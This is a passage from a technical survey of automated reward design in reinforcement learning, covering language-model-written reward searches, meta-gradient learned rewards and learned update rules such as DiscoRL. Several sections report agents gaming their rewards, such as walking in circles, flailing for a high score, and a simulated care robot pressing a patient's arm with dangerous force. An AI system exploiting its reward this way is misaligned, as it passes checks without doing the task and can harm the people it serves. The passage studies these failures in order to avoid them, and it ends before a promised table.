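The designer should then retest the final reward and the best of the discarded ones with fresh random seeds. Tuning picks the best of a few noisy results, so the winner's original results tend to overstate its performance. The retest should also include a different learning rate and at least one other algorithm. If that is impractical, the designer can state which learning context the reward was tuned for. To compare two algorithms fairly, the designer should tune a reward separately for each, with the same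 number of attempts, and judge both algorithms by the task measure. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives general guidance on such comparisons.

Finally, the designer reports both the task measure and the return from the training reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also recommend reporting each part of the reward separately, along with results for different groups of users or machines, because the average can be good even if one robot never works. Comparing the task measure with the training return also helps to locate a fault. If neither improves, the agent isn't learning, and the cause could be poor exploration, too little data or a reward that is too hard to learn from. If the training return rises while the task measure stays flat, the agent is learning, but the reward is training it to do something other than the task.

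## Searching for reward functions with programs and language models

A program can run the trial-and-error loop in the designer's place. It proposes several rewards at once, trains an agent on each, scores the agents and revises the best reward. In recent systems, a language model writes the rewards as code. Researchers usually test each new system on their own choice of tasks, which makes the systems hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 published methods into one framework, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), so that researchers could run them under the same conditions.

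### One round of the loop

One BIRD run used a method called Eureka to make a simulated robot arm press a button. A language model received the environment's source code, without its usual reward, and a description of the task. It then wrote eight reward functions in Python. Most such functions are weighted sums, and these had terms such as "reach", "press" and "center".

The program checked that each candidate's code ran and returned finite numbers, and all eight passed. It then trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps and measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%, although the same model had written both from the same instructions. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the model how each of that reward's terms had changed during training. The model then wrote revised versions for the next round.

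Other methods change one or more of these stages. CARD screens rewards more strictly by storing runs from earlier rounds and skipping training on any new reward that fails to rank the successful runs above the failed ones. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner and combines parts of two rewards to make a new one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges every reward tried so far in a tree and chooses which branch to extend, as a game-playing program chooses which line of play to explore.

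The scoring stage matters most for the designer. Most methods choose the best reward function using a score that the benchmark supplies. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) introduces RDA, a method that does not need that score. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, then uses visual observations of each trained agent to rate how well it completed each subtask.

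### From evolved programs to Eureka

Singh and colleagues found their best Hungry-Thirsty reward by trying every combination of a few fixed values. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) searched for rewards in the same environment with genetic programming, which keeps the most successful programs in each generation and mutates and recombines them to make the next. An evolved reward with the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, beat the brute-force winner because its values didn't have to come from a fixed list. Adding the agent's position as an input enlarged the search but led to a slightly better reward. Adding up to four inputs of random numbers slowed the search relatively little. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) describes the method in more detail.

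Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google (2018) searched only over the weights on reward terms that a person had chosen. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, they trained robots to drive to a goal without hitting anything. The training reward had six terms, including distance to the goal, collisions and turning speed. A search program tried different weights, scored each trained agent only by whether it reached the goal, and used the results to choose the next weights. After a second search for the size of the neural network, the robots were 26% more successful in new buildings than robots using comparison methods.

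Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to four simulated bodies, training up to 1,000 agents per search. They also varied the score used to pick the winner. A humanoid learning to stand up rose steadily to just above kneeling when they selected for height, but jumped and fell over in a loop when they selected for the usual hand-tuned reward.

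In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write whole reward functions, so a person no longer had to choose the terms. They tested this in 29 simulated environments with ten kinds of robot. They ran five searches per environment, each with five rounds of 16 candidates. In 24 of the 29 environments (83%), Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The average improvement was 52%, measured on scores scaled to make the tasks comparable.

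This comparison gave Eureka one advantage and the human-written rewards another. Eureka could choose among as many as 400 candidates per environment using the same score that was later used to evaluate it. The learning settings came from the benchmark, whose developers had tuned them to work well with the human-written rewards.

Ma and colleagues also acknowledged that the score might not match what people want. In one test, a person commented on how a simulated humanoid ran, and the language model used those comments to revise the reward. The new gait was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it. Researchers have since used similar methods to search for update rules and better ways to train language models.

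### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Later papers reported further gains. Gao and colleagues found that RF-Agent beat earlier methods on 17 tasks. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model three roles: inventing unusual rewards, stabilising the current best one and combining good ones. On six of the paper's tasks, with scores scaled so that the human-written rewards score 1, R2E averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent, 1.85 for REvolve and 1.46 for Eureka.

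The differences between methods were less clear in BIRD, which does not include R2E. BIRD compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, using the same language model throughout and the same learning algorithm within each group of tasks. All the methods except CARD trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks and RDA in the fourth. None of the others consistently beat another. The matched budget may have disadvantaged some methods. RF-Agent, for example, uses a long search history but ran for five rounds instead of its usual 11.

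The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the policy from the point in training when its return was highest, instead of the final policy
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring candidates by whether the agent completed the task
- showing the language model the previous four turns of its conversation.

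The other 26 had no clear benefit. They included giving the language model the environment's source code, adding advice on reward engineering and keeping 16 candidates instead of one. Feedback on each term of the reward didn't clearly help, although removing it from Eureka had reduced the average score by 28.6% in Ma and colleagues' test. The newer language model may need less help, or the benefit may depend on the task. Nine tasks are also too few to rule out small effects. But 30 comparisons at the usual 95% level would produce one or two false positives on average, so one of the four successes could be due to chance.

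The BIRD researchers next looked for a good combination by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, starting from RDA. The final one, ERA-U, added five simple choices to RDA, including writing down the idea behind a reward before coding it and keeping the old winner unless a new reward beat it. A second version, ERA-S, differed only in picking winners with the benchmark's own reward instead of a visual judge. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and they kept those places when the researchers left out the tasks used for development. Like RDA, both start each new policy from the best earlier one, so later policies benefit from earlier training. This gave them an advantage over Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent, which train every policy from scratch.

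Successful searches found rewards that trained good agents without closely resembling the expert-written reward that came with the benchmark. The researchers compared that reward with the best candidate from each round, using a distance measure that ignores potential-based hints. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods they checked, and it had almost no correlation with how well the agents performed.

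### How much revision helps

A search can generate all its candidate reward functions as first attempts, or generate fewer and revise them. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of Eureka did better than 32 first attempts. In BIRD, with 16 candidates in total, the split between first attempts and revisions made little difference on seven of ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once did worst. Revision therefore seems to help mainly on tasks that first attempts don't already solve.

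Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied reward functions written by language models on small grids where an agent must complete steps such as finding a key and opening a door. On one grid, agents trained on a language model's first attempt at a reward function succeeded 58% of the time on average. The success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across different reward functions, but only 0.3 across repeated training runs with the same one.

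One of the bad rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, like the simulated cyclist that circled to collect progress rewards, and it reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding.

Revising the rewards after short training runs raised average success on that grid to 97.6%. But the instructions for revision included a list of common mistakes that was missing from the instructions for the first attempts. The researchers repeated the test with three language models on two grids, this time providing the list and a fuller description of the environment from the start. Revision changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the original gain may have come from better instructions.

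Revision can also make a reward worse when the feedback is wrong. Wang and colleagues' program warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. Their simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward was around 2,000. The program therefore gave this warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Replacing the warning with a check on whether returns were rising or falling stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents.

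### High scores for strange behaviour

A search can improve only what its score measures. To check the scores in BIRD, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully each agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their average completion ratings with the average benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

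| Task suite | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care of a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. In Assistax, a robot arm helps a simulated patient, for example by scratching an itch. The raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, so they rated the robot too highly. In HumanoidBench, the score was flawed. Nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs while moving forward. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned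 similar scores.

In the most worrying case, an Assistax policy for scratching an itch scored well on the task's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms and would be enough to cause severe pain.

With only two raters, both authors of the paper, the correlations are rough estimates. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The force on the patient's arm, though, is measured, so it doesn't depend on their opinions.

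Changing the score used to select the best reward function can help. Lee and colleagues tested Eureka and RDA on a humanoid that had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's rewards, the humanoid learned to throw or kick the package there. Partway through RDA's search, its visual judge detected that the robot was pushing with its torso. The revised reward gave credit for moving the package forward only while both hands were touching it. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but RDA's success rate was slightly lower.

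Those scores also came from a vision-language model, an older one from the company that made RDA's judge, so the two may miss the same faults. BIRD reports that its visual judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On policies with high benchmark scores, the judge's average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the human raters' error. Such a judge is least reliable late in a search, when it has to choose between good candidates.

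### The cost of a candidate

Every candidate that passes screening normally needs a full training run. Lee and colleagues raised RDA's average success rate on two difficult tasks from 20% to 100% by increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight, which required eight times as much training. In BIRD, a single search on HumanoidBench took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The main results required about 1,500 searches across all the tasks, with roughly 200,000 calls to language models. Eureka's larger searches were practical because its simulator could speed up training by as much as a thousandfold.

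Better screening of candidate rewards would save training runs, but it is difficult when most candidates look reasonable. In one test, the BIRD researchers checked whether each reward scored an expert's run above random behaviour, and the check rejected none of about 600 candidates. Another option is to train fewer candidates. CARD, which writes one reward per round, used about a tenth as much training as the other methods. Its agents did worse, but by less than the BIRD researchers expected from so large a cut in training.

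## Learning a reward by gradient while the agent trains

A search gets one score for a candidate reward from each training run. The run contains more information, because the reward enters each of the agent's learning steps in a known way. A program can use calculus to work out during a single run which small change to the reward would have made the agent better at the task.

### The derivative through one learning step

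Let φ be the agent's parameters, such as the weights of its policy network, and θ the adjustable parameters of the training reward. The agent takes one learning step of size α uphill on its training return, J_train:

φ′ = φ + α × ∂J_train(φ, θ)/∂φ.

The program then scores the updated agent with the task measure, J_task(φ′). The reward parameters affect this score only through the step that produced φ′, so the chain rule gives

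dJ_task/dθ = dJ_task/dφ′ × dφ′/dθ.

The meta-gradient is the product of two factors. The first is the effect of the agent's parameters on the task measure, which ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate. The second is the effect of the reward parameters θ on the agent's learning step. The outer loop moves θ a little in the direction of the meta-gradient, the agent takes its next step using the revised reward, and the two updates alternate for the rest of training.

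Suppose an agent chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0. It picks the good one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), which is 0.5 when φ = 0. The training reward for the good action is 1 + θ, where θ is a bonus that starts at 0. The average training reward is p(1 + θ), and its slope with respect to φ is p(1 − p)(1 + θ) = 0.25(1 + θ). With a step size of 1, the new parameter is

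φ′ = 0.25(1 + θ) = 0.25,

and p rises to 0.562. The task measure is the average true reward, which equals p. Its slope at the new parameter is 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.246, and each unit of bonus adds 0.25 to φ′, so the meta-gradient is 0.246 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. A bonus of 0.1 would have raised p by about 0.006. If the bonus were on the bad action, the meta-gradient would be −0.06 and the outer loop would turn the bonus into a penalty.

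In this example the bonus acts only as a larger step size. A bonus of 1 takes p to 0.622, and so does a step size of 2 with no bonus. The meta-gradient stays positive however large the bonus gets, so the outer loop would keep raising the bonus. This is one reason practical systems often keep the learned reward between −1 and 1.

In a task with many situations, a learned reward, unlike a step size, can encourage one action and discourage another in the same update. It can also reward an action immediately when the benefit to the task comes hundreds of steps later.

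### Rewards for agents that plan

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced what they believed was the first method for improving a reward during a single agent's lifetime. Their agents plan a few steps ahead, using the reward to score each action, and usually pick the action with the highest score. The reward parameters therefore determine the policy, and the program can adjust them like any other policy parameters. Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, the reward settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum.

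They tested the method on the grid where a bird looks for worms in three corridors. As before, birds that planned far enough ahead (here six steps) gained nothing from a different reward, while all the others ate more worms with an adjustable one. When the reward had a separate value for every situation and action, birds approached the best possible score however far ahead they planned. A more compact reward, based mainly on how recently the bird had visited each place, worked sooner for birds that planned three to five steps ahead, but birds that planned fewer steps never reached the best score with it.

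In another test, the bird planned with a faulty map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and deeper planning made it even slower. All the birds still reached the best score eventually, because a flexible enough reward can compensate for a faulty map.

### Rewards for agents that learn

A planning agent can act on a changed reward immediately, but a learning agent responds more slowly because its behaviour also reflects all the rewards it received earlier. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used the one-step meta-gradient for learning agents. A second neural network produces an extra reward, which they call an intrinsic reward, for each observation and action. The policy learns from the sum of this reward and the task's reward, while the reward network learns only from the task's reward.

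Scoring the updated policy properly would take a new episode after every update. To save data, Zheng, Oh and Singh reuse the old episode and give each action more or less weight depending on how likely the new policy is to choose it.

Agents with a learned reward outperformed ordinary agents on each of 15 Atari games. On nine of them, the margin was more than 10% on a scale based on human scores. Some of the improvement may come from extra tuning, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward and reported the best results, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings.

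A second experiment used the same settings throughout to train five simulated bodies to move, with the task's reward arriving only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of them and made the fifth, a four-legged body called Ant, worse. Policies trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as policies trained on both rewards for three bodies, worse for one and better for one.

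### Rewards that cover a whole lifetime

A reward network trained only on the effect of the agent's next update gets little signal to encourage exploration that helps many episodes later. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, instead evaluate the learned reward by the total task reward the agent collects over its lifetime, from its first random actions through hundreds of episodes. The reward network keeps a memory of the agent's whole lifetime and is trained over many lifetimes. Each new agent starts from scratch and learns only from the rewards the network produces.

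In one small grid, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The values stayed fixed for a lifetime but differed between lifetimes. The learned reward led each agent to try A and C in its first few episodes and then return to whichever was better, and it discouraged the agent from ever visiting B. In a variant where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward became negative shortly before the swap. This made the agent's choices more random, so it adapted faster.

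In a harder grid, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the task's own reward never learned to open one, while those with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible. The comparison favors the learned reward, because the reward network had already trained on many similar tasks.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with RL² and MAML, fast-adaptation methods that transfer a policy instead of a reward. RL² did better when the actions stayed the same, because its agents already knew how to move around the grid. When they swapped left with right and up with down, both RL² and MAML did badly, but new agents could still learn from the learned reward. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves. It depends on where the agent ends up, not on which action took it there, so it remains useful when the actions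 change.

The reward also worked for Q-learning agents, although it was developed with a different algorithm. This is encouraging because Booth and colleagues found that rewards often fail to carry over between algorithms, but the test covered only one change of algorithm, on a small grid.

### Learning how much to trust a hint

Designers often have hints to offer but don't know how good they are. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, keep the designer's hint and learn a weight for it in each situation:

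training reward = task reward + weight × hint.

In one version of Cart Pole, the agent lost 1 point when the pole fell and got a hint of 0.1 for each push that helped to straighten it. The two versions of the method that use meta-gradients raised the average weight on the hint from 1 to between 1.5 and 1.8. The researchers then reversed the hint to penalise those pushes. The weights became negative, and the agents kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps. Agents that simply added the reversed hint to the reward did poorly throughout.

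A single weight for the whole hint learned faster and did better in both of these tests, because the hint was either always good or always bad. Separate weights were better when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for one leaning the other way.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, also learn how to combine hints with the task's reward, but they let the agent finish learning before they calculate the gradient. At that point the slope g of the training objective is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the agent's parameters must shift until the slope is zero again. With one parameter for the agent and one for the reward, the shift is

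dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ)/(∂g/∂φ).

For example, if g = 2θ − 4φ, the agent settles at φ = θ/2, and the formula gives 2/4 = 0.5. This calculation doesn't require a record of the agent's learning steps. In a neural network, ∂g/∂φ is a huge matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, so Gupta and colleagues approximate its effect without storing the matrix.

They tested the method on Cart Pole and Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, the hint rewarded the actions of either a good policy or a bad one, and the best possible score is 500. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The hint there rewarded speed, and the best possible score is about 1.

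| Use of the hint | Cart Pole, good hint | Cart Pole, bad hint | Mountain Car, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 487 | 476 | 0.90 |
| Added directly | 499 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based formula | 9 | 500 | 0 |

The learned combination did slightly worse than adding a good hint directly, but it avoided the collapse that came from adding a bad one directly. The potential-based formula's usual guarantee didn't apply on Cart Pole, because the hints there depended on the action. With a discount factor γ below 1, two good actions in a row earn γ × hint − hint, which is negative, so the formula penalised the agent for following good advice.

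### Short horizons, memory and a moving agent

A meta-gradient computed over only a few updates favours changes that help quickly. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) measured this effect for learning rates. Tuning the learning rate to improve results 100 or even 1,000 steps ahead worked far worse than using a fixed rate chosen by hand, and sometimes training almost stopped.

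Learned rewards have the same problem, because exploration often lowers the score at first. When Zheng and colleagues scored their lifetime reward by single episodes instead, it did worse in three of the four grids. If an agent tried object A and received −1, the episode counted against the learned reward that had led it to try A, even though the agent had learned to avoid A.

Looking further ahead makes the estimate noisier, as *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) confirmed. It also found a second source of bias in many estimates. They leave out the fact that a different reward would lead to a different policy, which would collect different experience for later updates.

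A longer horizon also takes more memory, because the program needs a record of every learning step it differentiates through. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) reduces memory use by storing only the essentials of each step, recalculating the rest, and doing part of the differentiation in a different order. The stored record still grows with the number of steps. For one of the paper's test networks, which had 489 million weights, 100 copies of the weights alone would take about 196 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Zheng and colleagues avoid storing a whole lifetime by differentiating through a limited number of updates and using a learned estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards.

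The outer loop also has to adjust the reward for an agent that keeps changing. In the two-action example, the meta-gradient is about 0.06 when the agent picks the good action half the time, but only about 0.0001 when the agent picks it 99% of the time, so the reward almost stops changing. A reward adjusted for an experienced agent may also be unsuitable for a beginner. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving their learned weights to new Cart Pole agents. The new agents learned faster than the original ones, so the weights were useful from the start, at least on this simple task.

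Some outer scores depend on the reward directly as well as through the agent, for example when the reward has to match people's stated preferences. The direct part of the gradient is much easier to calculate than the rest, but *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that using only this part can leave training stuck at a poor solution if it points in a different direction from the full gradient.

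### Newer ways to estimate the gradient

Several recent methods avoid the Hessian by giving the agent a small bonus for acting randomly. Under the best policy, the probability of each action is then proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's value and β is the weight of the randomness bonus. The outer loop can differentiate this formula instead of the learning process.

With β = 1, the best policy in the two-action example picks the good action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(1 + θ))), which is 0.731 without a bonus. The derivative with respect to the bonus is about 0.20, compared with 0.06 after a single learning step. It is smaller after one step because the agent has only started to adjust to its reward, whereas the best policy reflects full adjustment.

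*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses this approach and proves that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

In one simple case, the best reward has an exact formula. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider a model that predicts noisy measurements. Its reward is −u × error², plus a randomness bonus with weight λ. The outer score is the probability the model assigns to the real data. If the noise has variance σ², the best penalty weight is u = λ/(2σ²), so the penalty should be smaller when the data are noisier. A larger u would make the model's predictions too confident.

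These methods all assume that the outer loop has access to the agent's reward. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, study cases where it doesn't, such as a system that must anticipate human drivers. The outer loop can estimate the reward from the agent's behaviour, but behaviour is the same with or without a potential-based hint. The hint does change the agent's values, so it biases the outer gradient. The researchers prove that combining observations from sufficiently varied environments removes this bias when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

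### Outer loops without a meta-gradient

Other methods don't differentiate through the agent's learning. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward network as a second reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives to the first agent, and it receives more reward when the first agent does better at the task. This approach works with any learning algorithm and takes less memory, but the training signal can be noisier because the method doesn't use what is known about how rewards change a policy.

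They tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks in which the positions of the arm and goal varied. New agents, given only 4,000 steps to learn each task, succeeded more often with the learned reward than with a detailed handwritten one, even though the reward network received information only about whether they had succeeded. Training the network on similar tasks had required the detailed rewards, so the designer still had to write them.

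Evolutionary search needs even less information. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) used it in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to train agents to cope with changes in physics, such as different friction or body weight. The agents trained in one environment, and the outer loop adjusted the weights of an extra reward using only a final score from each of 25 other environments.

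In new environments, a one-legged hopping robot scored 1,674 on average with the evolved reward, 1,260 with direct training in all 26 environments, and 622 with ordinary training. For a two-legged running robot, direct training scored highest, at 4,956, compared with 3,992 for the evolved reward and 2,563 for ordinary training.

The full search used about 492 million training steps, compared with 30 million for ordinary training. It also kept the best of 60 policies in every round, which could improve the results even if the extra reward did nothing. The researchers did not run the same search with the original reward, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the extra reward.

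## Learning the update rule itself

An agent with a learned reward still uses a hand-written formula to turn that reward into changes in its policy. Researchers have also used the outer loop to learn more and more of this formula. Their methods range from adjusting one or two numbers in the formula to replacing it with a neural network or an evolved program.

### Tuning the discount factor during training

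Most learning rules compare the agent's estimates with a return calculated from recent experience. This calculation uses a discount factor γ and often a setting λ, which controls how much the return relies on rewards the agent has received rather than its own estimate of what comes next. Designers normally fix both before training. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) adjust them while a single agent trains. After each update, they calculate a meta-gradient on a fresh batch of experience to determine which way to move γ and λ.

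They illustrate the idea with a ten-step chain. Every other step gives a reward of 0.1, and the steps in between give random rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The reliable rewards add up to 0.5, but the noise over the whole chain has a standard deviation of about 2.2 (√5). When each state had its own γ, the method learned low values for the noisy steps and high values for the reliable ones, which kept much of the noise out of the return.

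Xu and colleagues then trained agents on 57 Atari games, with one γ and one λ for each agent. The table gives median scores for games that began from positions in human play, where 100% is human level.

| Tuned by the outer loop | Hand-set discount 0.99 | Hand-set discount 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144% | 212% |
| λ | 157% | 214% |
| γ | 233% | 268% |
| γ and λ | 222% | 293% |

In the first two rows, the agent learns with the hand-set discount. In the last two, that discount appears only in the outer score, and the agent's own γ can change. The outer score needs a fixed discount because the program could otherwise raise the score by changing how it counts rewards. A person therefore still has to choose a discount factor, and the choice still matters. Tuning γ helped less when the games began with a few random idle moves. With a hand-set discount of 0.995, it raised the score only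 from 257% to 276%.

When γ changes, the agent's value estimates may still reflect the old value of γ. Xu and colleagues solved this problem by giving the agent's network the current γ as an input. Without that input, tuning γ led to a score of 183%, worse than the 212% from not tuning anything.

### Learning inside a network's memory

RL² goes further by having a network learn through changes in its memory. Two groups developed the idea in 2016, and both tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out.

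Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network on 20,000 pairs of slot machines, with 100 pulls for each pair. At every pull, the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward. They then froze its weights and gave it new pairs. The network still improved from pull to pull. It lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is close to the theoretical best. These results come from the best five of 100 combinations of settings. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance.

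The network can also use patterns that a general algorithm doesn't use. In one set of problems, one machine paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. After a single pull, the machine just played is 90% likely to be the good one if it paid out, and the other machine is 90% likely to be the good one if it didn't. UCB and Thompson sampling treat the machines as unrelated, so they learn nothing about one from the other. A network trained on such pairs can learn the connection.

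Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, found that the learned method compared best with hand-designed algorithms when it had few pulls. With 50 machines and ten pulls, it averaged 6.8 payouts, against 6.6 for the best hand-designed algorithm. With 500 pulls it averaged 439, while the Gittins index averaged 464 and random choice 250. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index, so the weakness was in the outer loop's learning algorithm and not in the network's memory.

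These networks learn to explore without being programmed to. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the outer loop rewards the total over several episodes, so information gathered in the first episode increases reward in the later ones. The drawback is that the learning method and the policy share the same weights, so a designer can't extract the method to train a different network.

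### A loss function shared by many agents

A loss function is a formula whose slope determines how the agent's weights change. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduces MetaGenRL, a method that replaces the policy's loss function with a small neural network. Because this network is separate from the agent, it can train new agents that start from random weights.

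In MetaGenRL, several agents, each in its own environment, use the same learned loss. Each agent also has a critic, a second network that estimates how good an action is and learns by an ordinary hand-written rule. MetaGenRL updates an agent's policy with the learned loss, uses the critic to estimate whether the new policy's actions are better, and computes the gradient of that estimate with respect to the weights of the loss. It then sums these gradients over all the agents to update the loss. Earlier work had evolved learned losses, which meant training many agents from start to finish to score each candidate. MetaGenRL can improve the loss while the agents are still training, and it did significantly better than the evolved version with the same amount of experience.

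The learned loss has about 15,000 weights, compared with 384,000 for the policy and critic together. Kirsch and colleagues argue that the loss can't easily memorise solutions to the training environments because it is small and separate from the policy. It trained agents in environments quite unlike those it was learned in, whereas RL² overfitted, and it sometimes beat hand-designed algorithms. But all the environments were simulated control tasks, and a person still had to specify that the critic should estimate future rewards.

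### Predictions with no fixed meaning

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) removed that last constraint with a method called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The agent produces a policy and a list of 30 numbers for each situation, and nobody specifies what the numbers should predict. The update rule is a network that works backwards through the agent's recent steps. For each step, it outputs how far to raise or lower the probability of the chosen action and what the 30 numbers should have been.

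This is hard to learn because the predictions have no effect on behaviour until the update rule uses them. The agent updates after every 20 steps, but most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000 steps, so a reward may arrive long after the update for the action that led to it. The predictions become useful because they can carry information across that gap.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG only on small grids and simple chains of choices. Some of the agent's predictions became large near rewards, and the high values then spread to neighbouring squares, much as ordinary value estimates do. The outer loop had therefore learned something close to a value function. LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of the training environments. A version that used an ordinary value function did much worse, so learning what to predict improved performance.

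The rule never receives the agent's observations, and its only information about the chosen action is that action's probability. It can therefore train agents with different observations and actions, and it transferred from the toy problems to a number of Atari games, where it performed respectably. A person still had to choose the learning rate for each new kind of environment.

### DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Its update rule is again a neural network, the meta-network, which takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and sets targets for the agent's policy and predictions. The agent then changes its weights to move its outputs towards those targets. As in LPG, some of the predictions have no assigned meaning.

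The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets are useless. A large population of agents shares it and trains in parallel, each agent in its own environment. Meta-gradient updates adjust the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. Each agent trains for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaces it. After discovery, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and it can train new agents in other environments.

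DiscoRL uses the mixed-mode method from *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, which can cut memory use more than tenfold. Even so, discovering the largest rule took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 Atari games. The researchers then used it unchanged to train new agents on two other benchmarks, ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. Adding those benchmarks to the training set produced a second rule, Disco103. The researchers tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games that were in neither training set.

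DiscoRL reached state-of-the-art performance on Atari, but it was also trained on Atari, so the other benchmarks are a better test of whether the rule is general. On those, it beat the best existing algorithms or was competitive with them. It also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those used to discover it, and the discovered rules improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. Oh and colleagues conclude that automated methods may lead the design of learning algorithms in future.

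### Testing DiscoRL under new conditions

DiscoRL needs many environments, and people have to build them. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried generating them with random neural networks instead. In each game, one network determines how the situation changes. Two others set the reward, half of which depends on matching an arbitrary strategy and half on the situation the agent reaches. Gaspard kept 16 games in which learning clearly beat simple patterns of actions, and trained a new rule on them using DiscoRL's procedure.

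The new rule trained better agents than its random starting version on all 26 games in the study: the 16 training games, four more generated games and six designed by people. It mostly did worse than DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015. The table gives average scores on the six human-designed games, where higher is better.

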